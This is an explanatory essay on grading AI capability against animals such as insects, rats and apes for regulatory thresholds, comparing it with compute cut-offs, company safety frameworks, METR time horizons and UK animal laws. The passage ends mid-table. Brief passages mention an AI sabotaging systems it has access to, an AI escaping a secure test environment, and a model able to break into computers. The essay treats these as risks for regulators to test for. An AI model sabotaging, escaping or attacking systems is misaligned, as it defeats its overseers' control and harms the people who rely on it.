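# Can AI capability be graded on an animal-equivalent scale for regulatory thresholds?

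## What an animal-equivalent grade would claim

Giving an AI system an animal-equivalent grade means claiming that it is as capable as a named species or group of animals, for example that a warehouse robot is as capable as an insect, or a chatbot as a rat. People who build AI have made such comparisons for decades, mostly in talks and essays. A regulator could try to use them in law by attaching duties to each level, so that the developer of a weak system faces little paperwork and the developer of a strong one faces a lot. The grades are appealing because most people have some idea of what a rat can do, but very little idea of what a score on an AI benchmark (a standard set of test questions) means.

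The draft rule below is an invention. No government has proposed it, but it gives the idea a form definite enough to test.

Under an invented draft rule, a developer would have to obtain a grade from the regulator before releasing an AI system. The developer of an insect-equivalent system would have to register it. The developer of a rat-equivalent system would also have to pay for an independent safety audit every year, and the developer of an ape-equivalent system would have to meet both requirements and hold a licence before release. The rule treats a system as equivalent to an animal if its capability matches that animal's.

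Clauses 2 to 4 are ordinary regulation. Each sets a threshold, the level at which a legal duty begins, and each relies on a reference species, the animal whose measured performance defines that level. "Insect" and "ape" are groups, so a real rule would have to name a species from each, such as the honeybee and the chimpanzee. Clause 5 is the problem, because "capability" could refer to many things and "matches" has at least three meanings that would give the same system different grades.

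### Where the comparison comes from

Engineers were naming machines after animals by about 1950, when the psychologist William Grey Walter built eight electronic "Tortoises" that circled a lighted hutch until their batteries ran low and then went in to recharge. In *The Universal Robot* (1991), Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, drew a "loose parallel" between robots and the evolution of animal intelligence, and put the best computer-controlled robots of the day level with the simpler invertebrates. He later graded Walter's machines well below tortoises because he thought simple bacteria behaved in equally engaging ways.

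Moravec (2000) gave the fullest version in *Robots, Re-Evolving Mind*, which forecast four generations of general-purpose robots. Lizard-like machines would do simple chores but handle only the situations their programmers had foreseen. Mouse-like machines would learn on the job from built-in reward signals, positive for finishing quickly and negative for breaking something. Monkey-like machines would rehearse a task in an internal simulation before trying it, and human-like machines would reason abstractly.

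Moravec placed robots in this sequence by the speed of their computers, and he estimated the speed needed for each place from the retina. The retina's circuitry checks each of about a million small regions of the image for an edge or a movement about ten times a second, which makes ten million detections a second. A robot vision program needs at least 100 instructions for each detection, so matching the retina takes at least a billion instructions a second, or 1,000 MIPS (million instructions per second). The retina's circuitry weighs about 0.02 gram. Scaling up by weight gives 50,000 MIPS for a rat's one-gram brain and, after some rounding up, 100 million MIPS for a human brain of 1,500 grams. Moravec called the step from retina to whole brain a "risky extrapolation".

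Moravec's own figures support the warning. In the 2000 essay, a guppy-like computer runs at 1,000 MIPS and a lizard-like one at 5,000. In a later version of the argument, Scientific American's *Rise of the Robots*, which uses computers of 2008 as examples, those figures rise to 10,000 and 20,000, while the figures for the mouse and the monkey are unchanged. Both texts give about 2010 as the date for lizard-like robots, but a slide version of the earlier essay, *Robots*, gives 2020. A regulator who had written the lizard figure into law in 2000 would have set the threshold at a quarter of Moravec's later estimate.

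Moravec graded hardware without testing any lizards, so a lizard-speed computer running a payroll would get the same grade as one steering a robot through a house. He did not think speed was sufficient, since thousands of programmers would still have to write the software. He also said it would count against his view if robots could not master some animal skill even after their computers had matched the whole brain. But he was forecasting what fast computers will eventually do, and Clause 5 of the draft rule requires a finding about what a particular system can do now.

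Yann LeCun, Meta's former chief AI scientist and a winner of the 2018 Turing Award for work on deep learning, uses animals mainly to show what AI lacks. Currin (2024), in *Meta’s Yann LeCun Asks How AIs will Match — and Exceed — Human-level Intelligence*, quotes him telling an audience at Columbia University, "Existing systems don't understand the world as well as a housecat." Citi Newsroom, citing CNBC, reports that on another occasion LeCun said an AI system could pass the bar exam but could not load a dishwasher, and that AI had yet to reach "dog-level or cat-level" intelligence. He made the house cat comparison again in 2026, according to The Next Web's *A four-year-old has seen more of the world than ChatGPT*.

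LeCun's idea of "cat-level" AI is closer to a list of abilities than to the single scale the term suggests. He says cats have a mental model of the physical world, persistent memory, some ability to reason and a capacity for planning, according to Slashdot's *AI Threats 'Complete BS' Says Meta Senior Research*, which took the list from a *Wall Street Journal* interview. *Learning Abstractions* (LeCun and Manyika, 2026), an interview published two years later, makes a narrower claim: current AI does not come close to animals "at least in their understanding of the physical world and ability to plan". LeCun also says there that human intelligence is not general at all but "very specialized", and offers as proof a $30 gadget that beats its owner at chess. If he is right, it is hard to see what single quantity a "level" could refer to. A system that passes the bar exam but cannot load a dishwasher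 is above a cat in one respect and perhaps below it in another.

These remarks are an expert's opinion, and none of them reports an experiment in which cats and AI systems took the same test. LeCun has since founded a company with a reported $1 billion in seed funding, on the bet that language models are the wrong route.

### The nearest real schemes

No law or official proposal appears to use an animal-equivalent threshold for AI. The closest published idea is an academic proposal about how to treat AI systems. In *Ethically Enslaving AI*, Tait (2025) sorts systems into five tiers by consciousness, self-awareness and agency, and would give those in Tier 3 protections like the ones in animal welfare law. A system's overall tier is the lowest of its tiers for those three traits. But the tiers aren't defined by comparison with any species, and Tait is mainly asking what people would owe to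 a machine, while the draft rule concerns what a developer owes to everyone else. These questions can have different answers, since a system might feel nothing and still be dangerous.

Two other schemes grade capability without using animals. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body, released a trial version of its AI Capability Indicators in June 2025. They cover nine human abilities, including language, problem solving, vision and social interaction, on five-level scales. Level 1 covers problems that AI has already solved, such as keyword search, and level 5 is performance that reproduces every aspect of the human ability. According to the OECD's *Constructing a framework to measure AI capabilities*, many of the upper levels have no adequate test yet, so experts use their judgement where tests are missing. The experts placed the AI of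 November 2024 at levels 2 to 3. The scales are still current, but those ratings are out of date because systems have improved a great deal in the two years since.

The OECD hopes the indicators will help governments see which levels of performance raise safety concerns, but no legal duty depends on them. Their main use so far has been in labour economics. *The OECD AI exposure measure* (2026) compares AI's capabilities with the requirements of different occupations. The OECD's experts also drafted a tenth indicator, for consciousness, but the OECD left it out of the trial release.

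The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on large-scale risks from technology, came closer to the form of the draft rule in February 2025 with *Safety Standards Delivering Controllable and Beneficial AI Tools*. Its proposal assigns a system to Tiers 0 to 3 by how many of three properties are strong: autonomy (acting over many steps with little human oversight), generality (handling a wide range of tasks, including ones it wasn't trained for) and intelligence (matching human experts on the tasks it does best). Developers have no duties in Tier 0 and face safety audits before deployment in Tier 1. Tier 2 adds registration before training, and national authorities must approve an assessment showing that the risk of major harm is below a set level. In Tier 3, the developer needs approval of a safety plan before training and a formal, mathematical verification before deployment.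 Tier 4, like a threshold in the EU's AI Act, depends on computing power alone, and the institute would prohibit systems in it until countries agree to lift the cap.

Both schemes measure AI against human performance. The institute says that only *Homo sapiens* currently combines all three properties, which places every other animal somewhere below Tier 3. Neither scheme distinguishes a rat's level from an ape's.

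### Three meanings of "rat-level"

Suppose a developer and a regulator disagree about whether a system is rat-equivalent under clause 5. They may agree on every fact about the system and still disagree, because the phrase can mean any of the following:

- **The same overall rank.** Someone puts animals and machines in a single order of capability, and the system comes out level with the rat.
- **The same score on a named test.** The rat and the system do equally well on, say, one particular maze.
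- **The same ability profile.** An ability profile is a separate score for each ability, left uncombined. The system matches the rat on each one, weaknesses included.

The figures in this table are invented. They show System X, which is rat-equivalent only on a named test. Every test has a maximum score of 100.

| Test | Insect | Rat | Ape | System X |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Remembering a maze | 40 | 80 | 90 | 80 |
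| Switching when the rewarded choice changes | 30 | 60 | 80 | 10 |
| Finding a way round a barrier | 20 | 50 | 90 | 5 |
| Keeping track of hidden food | 30 | 50 | 80 | 5 |
| **Average** | **30** | **60** | **85** | **25** |

System X ties with the rat on the maze test. Its average score is below the insect's, so on overall rank it does not reach the lowest grade in the draft rule. Its ability profile resembles none of the three animals. If "matches" means the maze score, the developer must pay for a yearly audit. If it means overall rank, the developer has no obligations, including registration. If it means the profile, the system has no grade, and the draft rule does not cover that case. A rule that required a full profile match would apply to almost no systems, because machines rarely have the same weaknesses as rats, though the profile may well be the most informative of the three measures.

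In the real schemes, systems with different ability profiles often share a rank. The OECD experts put both ChatGPT 4o and Sony's robot dog, AIBO, at level 2 on the social interaction scale. The chatbot had a strong social memory but no body and no sense of identity. The robot had a body and some basic social perception, but was worse at solving social problems. The institute's proposal puts both AlphaFold (Google DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins) and GPT-3 in Tier 1, AlphaFold because it is superb at one narrow task and GPT-3 because it was mediocre at many tasks. A regulator who knew only the tier would have little idea which hazards to look for.

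Moravec's comparisons to lizards and mice fit none of the three meanings, because he matched computing speed rather than performance. LeCun's comparison to a cat is closest to a profile.

### What the scores would measure

The animal columns of a real table would have to come from comparative psychology, which studies how different species behave and how they take in, process, store and act on information. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Methods in Comparative Cognition* describes the field as combining observation in the wild with controlled experiments, and drawing on ecology and neuroscience as well as psychology. Some of its findings are hard to reconcile with the old rankings of animals by intelligence. Western scrub jays hide food in many places and remember what they hid, where and when, which lets them avoid going back for worms that will have rotted. Cuttlefish appear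 to keep a similar record of their meals, although their ancestors split from the jays' more than 550 million years ago. The ability may have evolved separately in each because both live with an unpredictable food supply.

Much of the research on animal cognition involves ruling out other explanations for an animal's observable behaviour. Crows drop nuts onto roads and collect them once they have cracked. They may have learned that cars crack nuts, or they may just be dropping nuts from a height, as crows did before there were cars. An experimenter can compare how often they drop nuts when a car is coming and when the road is empty, while controlling for the season, the time of day and the distance to the nearest nut tree. Researchers have to infer any understanding behind the behaviour from comparisons like this.

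Psychologists use the term "construct" for an ability like this, which a test is meant to measure but nobody can observe directly. For example, an examiner infers a learner's driving skill from watching them change lanes and park. Construct validity is how well a test measures the construct it is named after. A written test on road signs has poor construct validity as a test of driving skill, because a person can memorise every sign and still be unable to steer.

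AI tests have the same weakness. José Hernández-Orallo and Kexin-Jiang Chen wrote the OECD scale for metacognition, which includes judging how likely one is to know an answer. They found that existing tests often confuse the demand for metacognition with the difficulty of the task. A system may fail because a question was hard, and the tester will then record poor self-knowledge. To separate the two, they estimated how much metacognition each question required and compared the results with those from general-purpose benchmarks. The score of 80 that System X shares with the rat needs similar treatment. The rat presumably scored 80 by remembering where it went, while a program might do so by logging every turn. Whether that counts as the same ability depends on what the maze was supposed to measure.

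What the 80 means also depends on the type of scale. An ordinal scale gives the order of levels but not the distances between them, like the finishing places in a race, where second place may be a second behind first or a minute. An interval scale has equal steps, but its zero is set by convention. In Celsius, the step from 10 to 20 degrees is the same size as the step from 20 to 30, yet 20 degrees is not twice as hot as 10. A ratio scale, such as weight, has equal steps and a true zero, so four kilograms is twice as heavy as two.

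The OECD's levels are ordinal, and their designers say only that they run in order of difficulty. The institute's tiers come from counting strong properties, but they are ordinal too, because a system with two strong properties is not necessarily twice as risky as a system with one. Moravec's MIPS do form a ratio scale, but they measure computing speed. A human brain rates 2,000 times as high as a rat brain on that scale, but nobody has shown that a person is 2,000 times as intelligent as a rat, or explained what that would mean.

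An ordinal scale is enough for duties that rise in steps, because the regulator only has to know that a system has reached the rat's level, not how far it falls short of the ape's. The averages in the invented table require more than an ordinal scale, because they treat ten points in the maze as equal to ten points at the barrier. If the maze counts for seven tenths of the total and each of the other tests for one tenth, System X scores 58 against the insect's 36. This reweighting moves System X from below the lowest grade to between insect and rat, so its developer now has to register it even though its capabilities haven't changed.

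## Deciding what the grade has to predict

The reweighting would force System X's developer to register it even though the system would be no more dangerous than before, so the developer could reasonably ask what registration is for. A threshold is useful only if systems above it are more likely than systems below it to cause the harm that legislators want to prevent, however accurately the grade is measured. Drink-driving limits meet this condition because drivers with more alcohol in their blood crash more often.

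Using an AI system's score to predict a harm relies on two assumptions. The score has to track some capability, and systems with more of that capability have to be more likely to do the harm. If either assumption is false, the regulator burdens the developers of harmless systems and lets dangerous systems through.

### Training compute in the EU's AI Act

The EU places extra duties on developers of general-purpose AI models "with systemic risk", roughly the risk of large-scale harm from the most capable models. These developers must evaluate their models, reduce the risks they find, report serious incidents and keep the models secure.

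Under Article 51 of the AI Act, a model belongs to this class if it has "high impact capabilities", which evaluators should judge with suitable technical tools, including benchmarks. The European Commission can also add a model with equivalent capabilities or impact, on its own initiative or after an alert from a scientific panel. Both routes require a good deal of judgement, but the law also presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities if its training took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (single steps of arithmetic, such as multiplying two numbers).

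That figure is a cut-off, the number that represents a threshold in practice. Training compute, the total amount of calculation used to train a model, is an easily counted proxy for capability, which is hard to measure. A developer can estimate it before training starts, long before anyone could test the model. Recital 111 of the AI Act, part of the preamble that explains the rules, describes compute as "one of the relevant approximations for model capabilities". Like Moravec's MIPS, compute measures what goes into a system rather than what the system can do.

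The proxy also becomes less reliable as algorithms improve. Suppose the compute needed to reach a given capability falls by two-thirds each year. A model that took 8 × 10²⁵ operations to train, well above the cut-off, could be matched two years later by one that took about 0.9 × 10²⁵, and the presumption would not apply to the newer model. The Commission can respond by changing the cut-off or by adding benchmarks and indicators, and two studies for the EU have looked at how to measure capability more directly. Under Recital 111, thresholds and benchmarks should be "strong predictors" of a model's generality, capabilities and associated systemic risk. The Commission could in principle add an animal-equivalent benchmark, but the benchmark would have to meet that standard.

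An advantage of the animal scale is that its reference point is steadier than the Act's, because animals' abilities change much more slowly than those of AI models. The Act defines high-impact capabilities as those that match or exceed the capabilities recorded in the most advanced general-purpose models, so its reference point moves whenever someone releases a better one. A model that met the definition in 2024 may be far behind the leading models today, even though it can still do everything it could do then. But a steady reference point helps only if a system's distance from it is related to harm.

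### Thresholds for one danger

The leading AI companies decide which capabilities to track by starting from the harms they could cause. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, a voluntary safety policy, covers biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI that improves AI. According to *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, OpenAI tracks a capability if its risk is plausible, measurable, severe, "net new" (beyond what existing technology already makes possible), and either instantaneous or impossible to remedy.

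The policy's "Critical" threshold for cybersecurity describes capabilities so close to the harm itself that nobody has to infer the danger from a model's general intelligence. A model reaches the threshold if, without human help, it can find unknown flaws in many well-defended real-world systems and write working attacks on them, or if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such targets given only a broad goal.

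OpenAI had to apply this threshold in 2026. On 7 August, it announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that Astra, an unreleased model, had reached the Critical level. It paused internal work with Astra that did not meet stricter security requirements and began monitoring every use of the model as an agent, meaning a system that takes actions as well as answering questions. *Path to Astra* explains that by 1 September, after more tests, OpenAI had concluded that Astra did meet the threshold, the first of its models to do so. OpenAI's isolated test environments and tighter protection of the model itself were sensible precautions for a system that can break into computers. The policy itself may soon change, because OpenAI has been rewriting it, as Constantin (2026) reported in August in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules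 after the Hugging Face breach*.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in force since July, sets separate thresholds for known and novel chemical and biological weapons. A model reaches the threshold for known weapons if it can significantly help people with basic technical training, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make and use a weapon that could kill on a catastrophic scale. Another threshold, for sabotage by the AI itself, applies to systems that people rely on heavily and that have extensive access to sensitive assets. Because this threshold depends partly on how people use the system, the same model, with the same animal-equivalent grade, could fall under it inside a major AI company but not in a homework app.

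Danger-specific thresholds are hard to measure, however. Anthropic states in the policy that it cannot yet give "highly specific advance detail" on which evaluations will show that a model has passed a threshold. Its threshold for automated AI research has caused the most trouble. One way to meet it is for AI's contribution to research to double the pace of progress, so that two years' worth of improvement takes one year. On 10 November 2026, Anthropic declared in a securities filing that it had met this threshold, based on "what we expect from future models" and its overall rate of progress. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) compares this declaration with Anthropic's report on its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, dated one day earlier, in which the company judged that the model did not meet the threshold.

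Outsiders can check only part of this. METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, tested Mythos 5.2 before its release and thought it unlikely that the model could fully automate AI research and development. METR saw a great deal of internal evidence for a broader study, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), but Anthropic redacted most of what METR had found most informative. A regulator with legal powers could demand the evidence, but it would still have to decide whether a company can cross a threshold on the basis of a forecast.

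### METR's time horizon

METR also maintains the best-known scale that measures general AI capability in a familiar unit, time. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines a model's 50% time horizon as the length of task, measured by how long a human expert takes, at which the model is expected to succeed half the time. A model that completes nearly all ten-minute tasks, half of four-hour tasks and hardly any week-long tasks has a 50% time horizon of four hours.

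*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) produced the first time-horizon figures by timing experts on software and research tasks and comparing models' success rates on the same tasks. The best models of early 2025 had time horizons of one to two hours, and the figure had doubled about every seven months since 2019, perhaps faster from 2024 on. METR's November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), found that public models were still improving rapidly but becoming harder to measure. The update added tasks that would take people far longer than the original ones, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

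A legal threshold of, say, 24 hours would have much the same appeal as "rat-level", since most people know what a day's work is. It would also have better evidence behind it, because people and machines attempted the same tasks. But few of the longest tasks have measured human times. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026 version) included 31 tasks of eight hours or more, and METR had timed people on only five of them and estimated the times for the rest.

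ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, estimated how much uncertainty in the human times affects the results. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, but the time horizons themselves were much less certain. If the human times were wrong by as much as individual people differ from one another, the horizons would shift by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, so a 24-hour horizon could be anywhere between about 10 and 55 hours. Forecasters can tolerate this error because they care mainly about the trend, but a regulator with a 24-hour cut-off can't, because the developer's duties depend on the value for one model.

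Another problem with hours is that time is a ratio scale for the person doing the task, but equal ratios of that time do not correspond to equal increases in difficulty for AI. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) reanalysed the results of 26 AI systems on 228 tasks and found that going from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier for AI than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

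A long time horizon should help predict some harms, such as those from automated AI research and cyberattacks, which both involve long stretches of software work. It is less useful for predicting performance on work that a computer cannot mark. According to Newsroom America, METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff found none of them useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

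Benchmark results may also overstate how well AI performs in real workplaces. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared time horizons extrapolated from general benchmark scores with figures that OpenAI and Google have published about their own internal work. At an 80% success rate, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's figure and 41 times as long as Google's. The gap shows that it would be risky for a rule to treat hours on a benchmark as hours on the job. It doesn't show that METR measured wrongly, because the extrapolations aren't METR's own measurements and the companies' tasks differ from METR's.

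### Which harm would "rat-level" predict?

Scores on the animal scale are less directly linked to harm than any of these. Rats spread disease, spoil stored food and gnaw through cables. These harms depend on their fleas, teeth and large litters, which an AI system that matched a rat at learning and memory would not have.

Astra can break into well-defended computer systems without step-by-step guidance, but it has no body. If the regulator's tests involve running a real maze or climbing round a real barrier, Astra would score nothing and rank below the insect, and none of the duties in the draft rule would apply. If the regulator instead described the maze in text, Astra might score as well as an ape, and its developer would then need a licence. That would probably be the right result, but only by luck, because navigating a maze has no obvious connection with breaking into computer systems.

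AI abilities are uneven enough to make this a general problem. Training by trial and error has brought fast progress in coding and mathematics, where a computer can check each answer, and much slower progress where it can't. A model that proves theorems may therefore be worse than a squirrel at moving through a tree. The evidence on physical tasks is weaker than the evidence on software, and much of it consists of remarks like LeCun's about the dishwasher. A firm comparison would need results from robots and agents that have attempted animal tasks. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) starts from the observation that AI capabilities vary greatly between types of task, and it looks beyond software to areas that include self-driving.

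The scale is better suited to robots than to predicting cyberattacks, and a regulator might reply that it was only ever meant for robots. A machine that can learn a building's layout, find ways round barriers and change its habits will turn up in more places and surprise more people than one that follows a painted line. But a higher grade doesn't necessarily mean more danger. A robot with a rat's ability to notice and avoid obstacles may hit fewer people than one with a beetle's, and the draft rule would then put the heavier duties on the safer machine. Weight, speed and grip strength probably matter more than either grade, and cognitive tests measure none of them.

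The regulator may be worried about escape, which rats are good at. It could then put the system in a secure test environment and see whether the system gets out. Knowing that a rat would also have got out would add very little to the result.

### How the law draws lines among animals

Legislators have been sorting animals for much longer than they have been sorting AI systems, so we can check whether they do it by intelligence. Two UK laws make good test cases, one written to protect animals and the other to protect the public from them.

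Under the Animal Welfare (Sentience) Act 2022, a committee reports on whether ministers have paid proper attention to animals' welfare when making policy. The original bill covered only vertebrates. The government had asked a team at the London School of Economics (LSE) to look at two groups of invertebrates: cephalopods, such as octopuses and squid, and decapods, such as crabs and lobsters. The team defined sentience as the capacity to have feelings, including pain, hunger and joy. Birch, Burn and colleagues (2021), in *Review of the Evidence of Sentience in Cephalopod Molluscs and Decapod Crustaceans*, went through more than 300 studies and judged each group of animals against eight criteria:

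1. It has nociceptors, the nerve endings that detect damage.
2. It has brain regions that bring together information from different sources.
3. Nerves connect the nociceptors to those regions.
4. Painkillers or local anaesthetics change how it responds to injury.
5. It weighs a threat against the chance of a reward.
6. It protects itself in flexible ways when injured or threatened.
7. It learns by association, beyond merely getting used to a stimulus or growing more sensitive to it.
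8. It shows that it values painkillers or anaesthetics when injured.

The team assigned each criterion one of six confidence levels, from "very high" to "no confidence", based on the amount and quality of the evidence. Evidence of sentience was "very strong" for a group that met seven criteria with high or very high confidence, "strong" for one that met five, and "substantial" for one that met three. The table shows how many criteria each of nine groups met with high or very high confidence.

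| Group | Criteria met, out of 8 | Evidence of sentience |
|---|---|---|
| Octopuses | 7 | Very strong |
| True crabs | 5 | Strong |
| Cuttlefish | 4 | Substantial |
| Squid | 4 | Substantial |
| Anomuran crabs (such as hermit crabs) | 3 | Substantial |
| Clawed lobsters and crayfish | 3 | Substantial |
| Spiny lobsters | 2 | Below the lowest grade |
| Nautiluses | 1 | Below the lowest grade |
| Penaeid shrimps | 1 | Below the lowest grade |

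Birch and colleagues did not use these counts as the kind of ladder that the draft rule needs. They recommended protection for every cephalopod and decapod, including the nautilus, which they credited with only one criterion. A low count usually meant that few scientists had studied the animal, and the team was never confident that a group had failed a criterion. They pointed out that the law already protects all vertebrates based on research on a few laboratory species such as rats. Eurogroup for Animals' *Decapods and cephalopods to be recognised as sentient beings under UK law* reports that the government accepted the argument for both groups and extended the bill to them.

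*Sentience in cephalopod molluscs*, an updated assessment, raises cuttlefish from four criteria to six and lowers octopuses from seven to six, which drops octopuses a grade. What octopuses feel presumably hasn't changed. But if Parliament had attached a duty to meeting seven of the eight criteria, octopuses would have lost its protection because scientists had reassessed the evidence.

Intelligence plays only a small part here. Associative learning is one of the eight criteria, and the psychologist Nicola Clayton warns in the review's foreword that an animal might manage some forms of it without feeling anything. Babies show why intelligence is a poor guide to pain. According to LSE's *Invertebrate sentience welfare and policy* (2023), many surgeons in the 1980s still believed that babies could not feel pain and rarely gave them anaesthetics.

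The *Dangerous Wild Animals Act 1976* requires anyone who wants to keep a listed animal privately to get a licence from the local council. Scotland's version of the list includes chimpanzees, elephants and lions, along with widow spiders, cobras and several scorpions. Keeping a chimpanzee requires the same kind of licence as keeping a widow spider, even though the two would be far apart in any ranking by intelligence. The only birds on the list are cassowaries and ostriches, and rats aren't on it, so a person can keep a crow or a rat without a licence under this Act.

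The list even divides single species, requiring a licence for a farmed wild boar but not an ordinary farm pig, and for a dingo but not a pet dog. It is crude in places, since the entry for bears explicitly includes the red panda, but it divides animals by their danger to people. The council also has to consider who will keep the animal. Eden District Council's *Dangerous wild animals* explains that officials inspect the conditions as well as the animal before they grant a licence. Anthropic's threshold for sabotage similarly takes access and reliance into account.

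Neither law ranks animals by intelligence, and they cover different sets of animals. The Sentience Act protects the octopus, which is not on the Scottish list of dangerous animals, and the reverse is true of the widow spider. For each law, legislators chose the property relevant to the harm and classified animals by it. An AI regulator can also choose a property for each harm, but a list of AI systems would be harder to make, because next year's version of a chatbot may differ greatly from this year's, while a species changes little in a year.

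### The case for a general level

There is still a good argument for grading general capability, because people can list only the dangers they have thought of. Widow spiders are on the list because people already knew about their bites, but the first harm from a new kind of AI system could be catastrophic. OpenAI requires the risks it tracks to be plausible and measurable, and a danger that nobody has imagined meets neither criterion. A threshold based on general capability could make developers slow down and check for dangers that nobody has yet identified.

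AI companies take this idea seriously. Anthropic watches automated AI research partly because it could make all the other listed threats, "and more", develop very quickly. *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026) reports that OpenAI has gone further and called for shared limits on how far AI systems may exceed human abilities. Developers would have to show that their safeguards were adequate before passing each limit. One proposed measure is perplexity, which reflects how well a model predicts text, but OpenAI left the exact threshold open.

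A general measure of capability can be useful as an alarm without precisely predicting performance in any particular job. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested six models on tasks from the research group Epoch AI's own work. None met the group's standard for an employee, including the two that lead its general index of capability, which is a reason not to infer job performance from an index. But an alarm only has to go off more often for the systems that turn out to be dangerous, and an index could do that even if it predicted job performance poorly.

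The draft rule's animal scale distinguishes between insects, rats and apes but has no levels above the ape, where most of the differences that matter between today's leading models would lie. The known large-scale dangers come from AI doing things that only humans have done before, such as designing weapons or writing software to attack other software, and OpenAI's proposed limits start from human abilities. An unlisted danger from a language model would probably also come from abilities above the ape level. The argument for an animal scale is stronger for robots, because animals still set a demanding standard for moving about in the world and nobody has much experience of living with machines that can meet it.

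The size of the duty also matters, because a false alarm does little harm if the developer only has to register the system and run some further tests, but a lot if the developer has to wait for a licence. A regulator could use a general level to decide which developers must test for particular dangers, and then use the results of those tests to decide who needs a licence.

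## Choosing a ladder of levels

A regulator who wants a general alarm still has to decide which levels it will have and what qualifies a system for each one. The draft rule takes its order of insect, rat and ape from common sense, and this kind of ranking is ancient. As Thomas (2016) notes in *Intelligence, Evolution of*, Aristotle ranked animals from lowest to highest, partly by intelligence, on a single ladder known as the scala naturae. In the twentieth century, the American psychologists M. E. Bitterman and Roger Thomas based their ladders on laboratory tests, which makes theirs far more useful to a regulator than Aristotle's.

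### A ladder or a tree

In 1969 William Hodos and C. B. G. Campbell accused their fellow psychologists of still believing in the scala naturae, a single ladder of species from lower to higher. As Macphail (1987) explains in *The comparative psychology of intelligence*, they argued that evolution produces a branching tree, with every living species at the tip of a branch. A goldfish and a rat share an ancestor that was neither, and both lines have been evolving for the same length of time since they split. A sequence of fish, turtle, pigeon, rat and monkey therefore doesn't represent the stages by which intelligence evolved, because none of these animals descends from any of the others.

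Research on brains supports the view of evolution as a branching tree. According to Patton, complex brains evolved from simpler ones several times, in molluscs such as octopuses, in bony fishes, in sharks and rays, and in reptiles and birds.

The fact that apes did not descend from rats matters for the draft rule, even though the rule doesn't mention descent and AI systems have no place on the evolutionary tree. The rule works only if ape-level systems can do everything rat-level systems can do, and more. If apes had descended from rats by adding abilities one at a time, this would be more or less guaranteed. Since they didn't, each may have abilities the other lacks, so someone has to check whether apes can do everything rats can.

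Defenders of ranking replied by appealing to anagenesis, or progressive improvement in evolution. On this view, unrelated animals can independently evolve the same grade of ability. In *Anagenetic Theory in Comparative Psychology*, Greenberg (1995) defends such grades and cites in support the palaeontologist Stephen Jay Gould, who thought that a series running from fish to human could be valid and valuable despite its "inevitably subjective basis".

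This subjectivity is a problem for a law. Greenberg favours ranking animals by how flexible their behaviour is, and starts from five levels that the psychologists Ethel Tobach and T. C. Schneirla proposed in 1968. They put all primates in the top level. Greenberg found this too coarse and divided that level into primates without language, apes that have learned some language, and humans. Someone more interested in navigation than in language would have divided it differently.

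Grading by relative brain size, which looks more objective, would put chimpanzees below capuchin and squirrel monkeys. The encephalization quotient divides an animal's brain size by the average for mammals of the same body weight, and a human's is about 7.56. Thomas reports values of 4.79 for a capuchin monkey, 2.81 for a squirrel monkey, and between 1.63 and 2.48 for four chimpanzees. Like Moravec's computing speeds, the quotient also measures hardware rather than performance.

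Macphail, a psychologist at the University of York, worked out that grades could mean what their defenders want only if each line of animals added the same mental mechanisms in the same order, with every new one depending on those before it. A higher grade would then contain the lower ones. If two species became clever by different paths, it may still be fair to call the one that solves more problems more intelligent, but there is little point in assigning them to successive stages. A language model acquires its abilities by training on text, a path unlike that of any animal.

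### Bitterman's ratlike and fishlike animals

Bitterman came closer than anyone to an animal-equivalent scale, because he graded animals using the names of other animals. *The Evolution of Intelligence*, his popular 1965 article in Scientific American, reported that animals differ qualitatively in how they learn. He was arguing against the view, which went back to Edward Thorndike's experiments around 1900, that all animals learn in basically the same way and differ only in how much and how fast. To find qualitative differences, Bitterman looked at whether species' performance changed in the same way under the same treatment, rather than comparing their numbers of errors.

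One of Bitterman's two tests was serial reversal, which Thomas (1986) describes in *Vertebrate Intelligence*. An animal chooses between two lit panels, which a fish strikes, a pigeon pecks and a monkey pushes. At first only the right-hand panel produces food. Once the animal reliably chooses that panel, the experimenter switches the food to the other one, and repeats this each time the animal learns the new side, usually for about 20 reversals. Every species eventually learned each reversal, but Bitterman wanted to know whether the later ones took fewer trials than the early ones. He classed animals that improved as "ratlike" and those that did not as "fishlike".

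In a visual version, the animal also had to choose between two colours, for example black rather than white, which swapped sides at random. This is logically harder because the animal has to learn that position is irrelevant as well as which colour is rewarded.

The other test was probability learning. *The Comparative Analysis of Learning* (Bitterman, 1975) describes a version in which red is the correct choice on a random 70% of trials and green on the other 30%. An animal that chooses wrongly may correct itself, so every trial ends with food. The best policy, called maximising, is to choose red first every time, which makes the first choice correct on 70% of trials. Rats and monkeys tend to do this or follow another system, such as choosing whichever colour was correct on the previous trial. Fish often use random matching, choosing red on a random 70% of trials and green on the rest. Their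 first choice is then correct on only 58% of trials (0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3). When experimenters changed the odds to 50:50, the choices of three goldfish also moved to 50:50. Bitterman called random matching fishlike and the more systematic patterns ratlike.

The table shows the labels that resulted, following Macphail's account.

| Animal | Spatial reversal | Spatial probability | Visual reversal | Visual probability |
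|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monkey | Ratlike | Ratlike | Ratlike | Ratlike |
| Rat | Ratlike | Ratlike | Ratlike | Ratlike |
| Pigeon | Ratlike | Ratlike | Ratlike | Fishlike |
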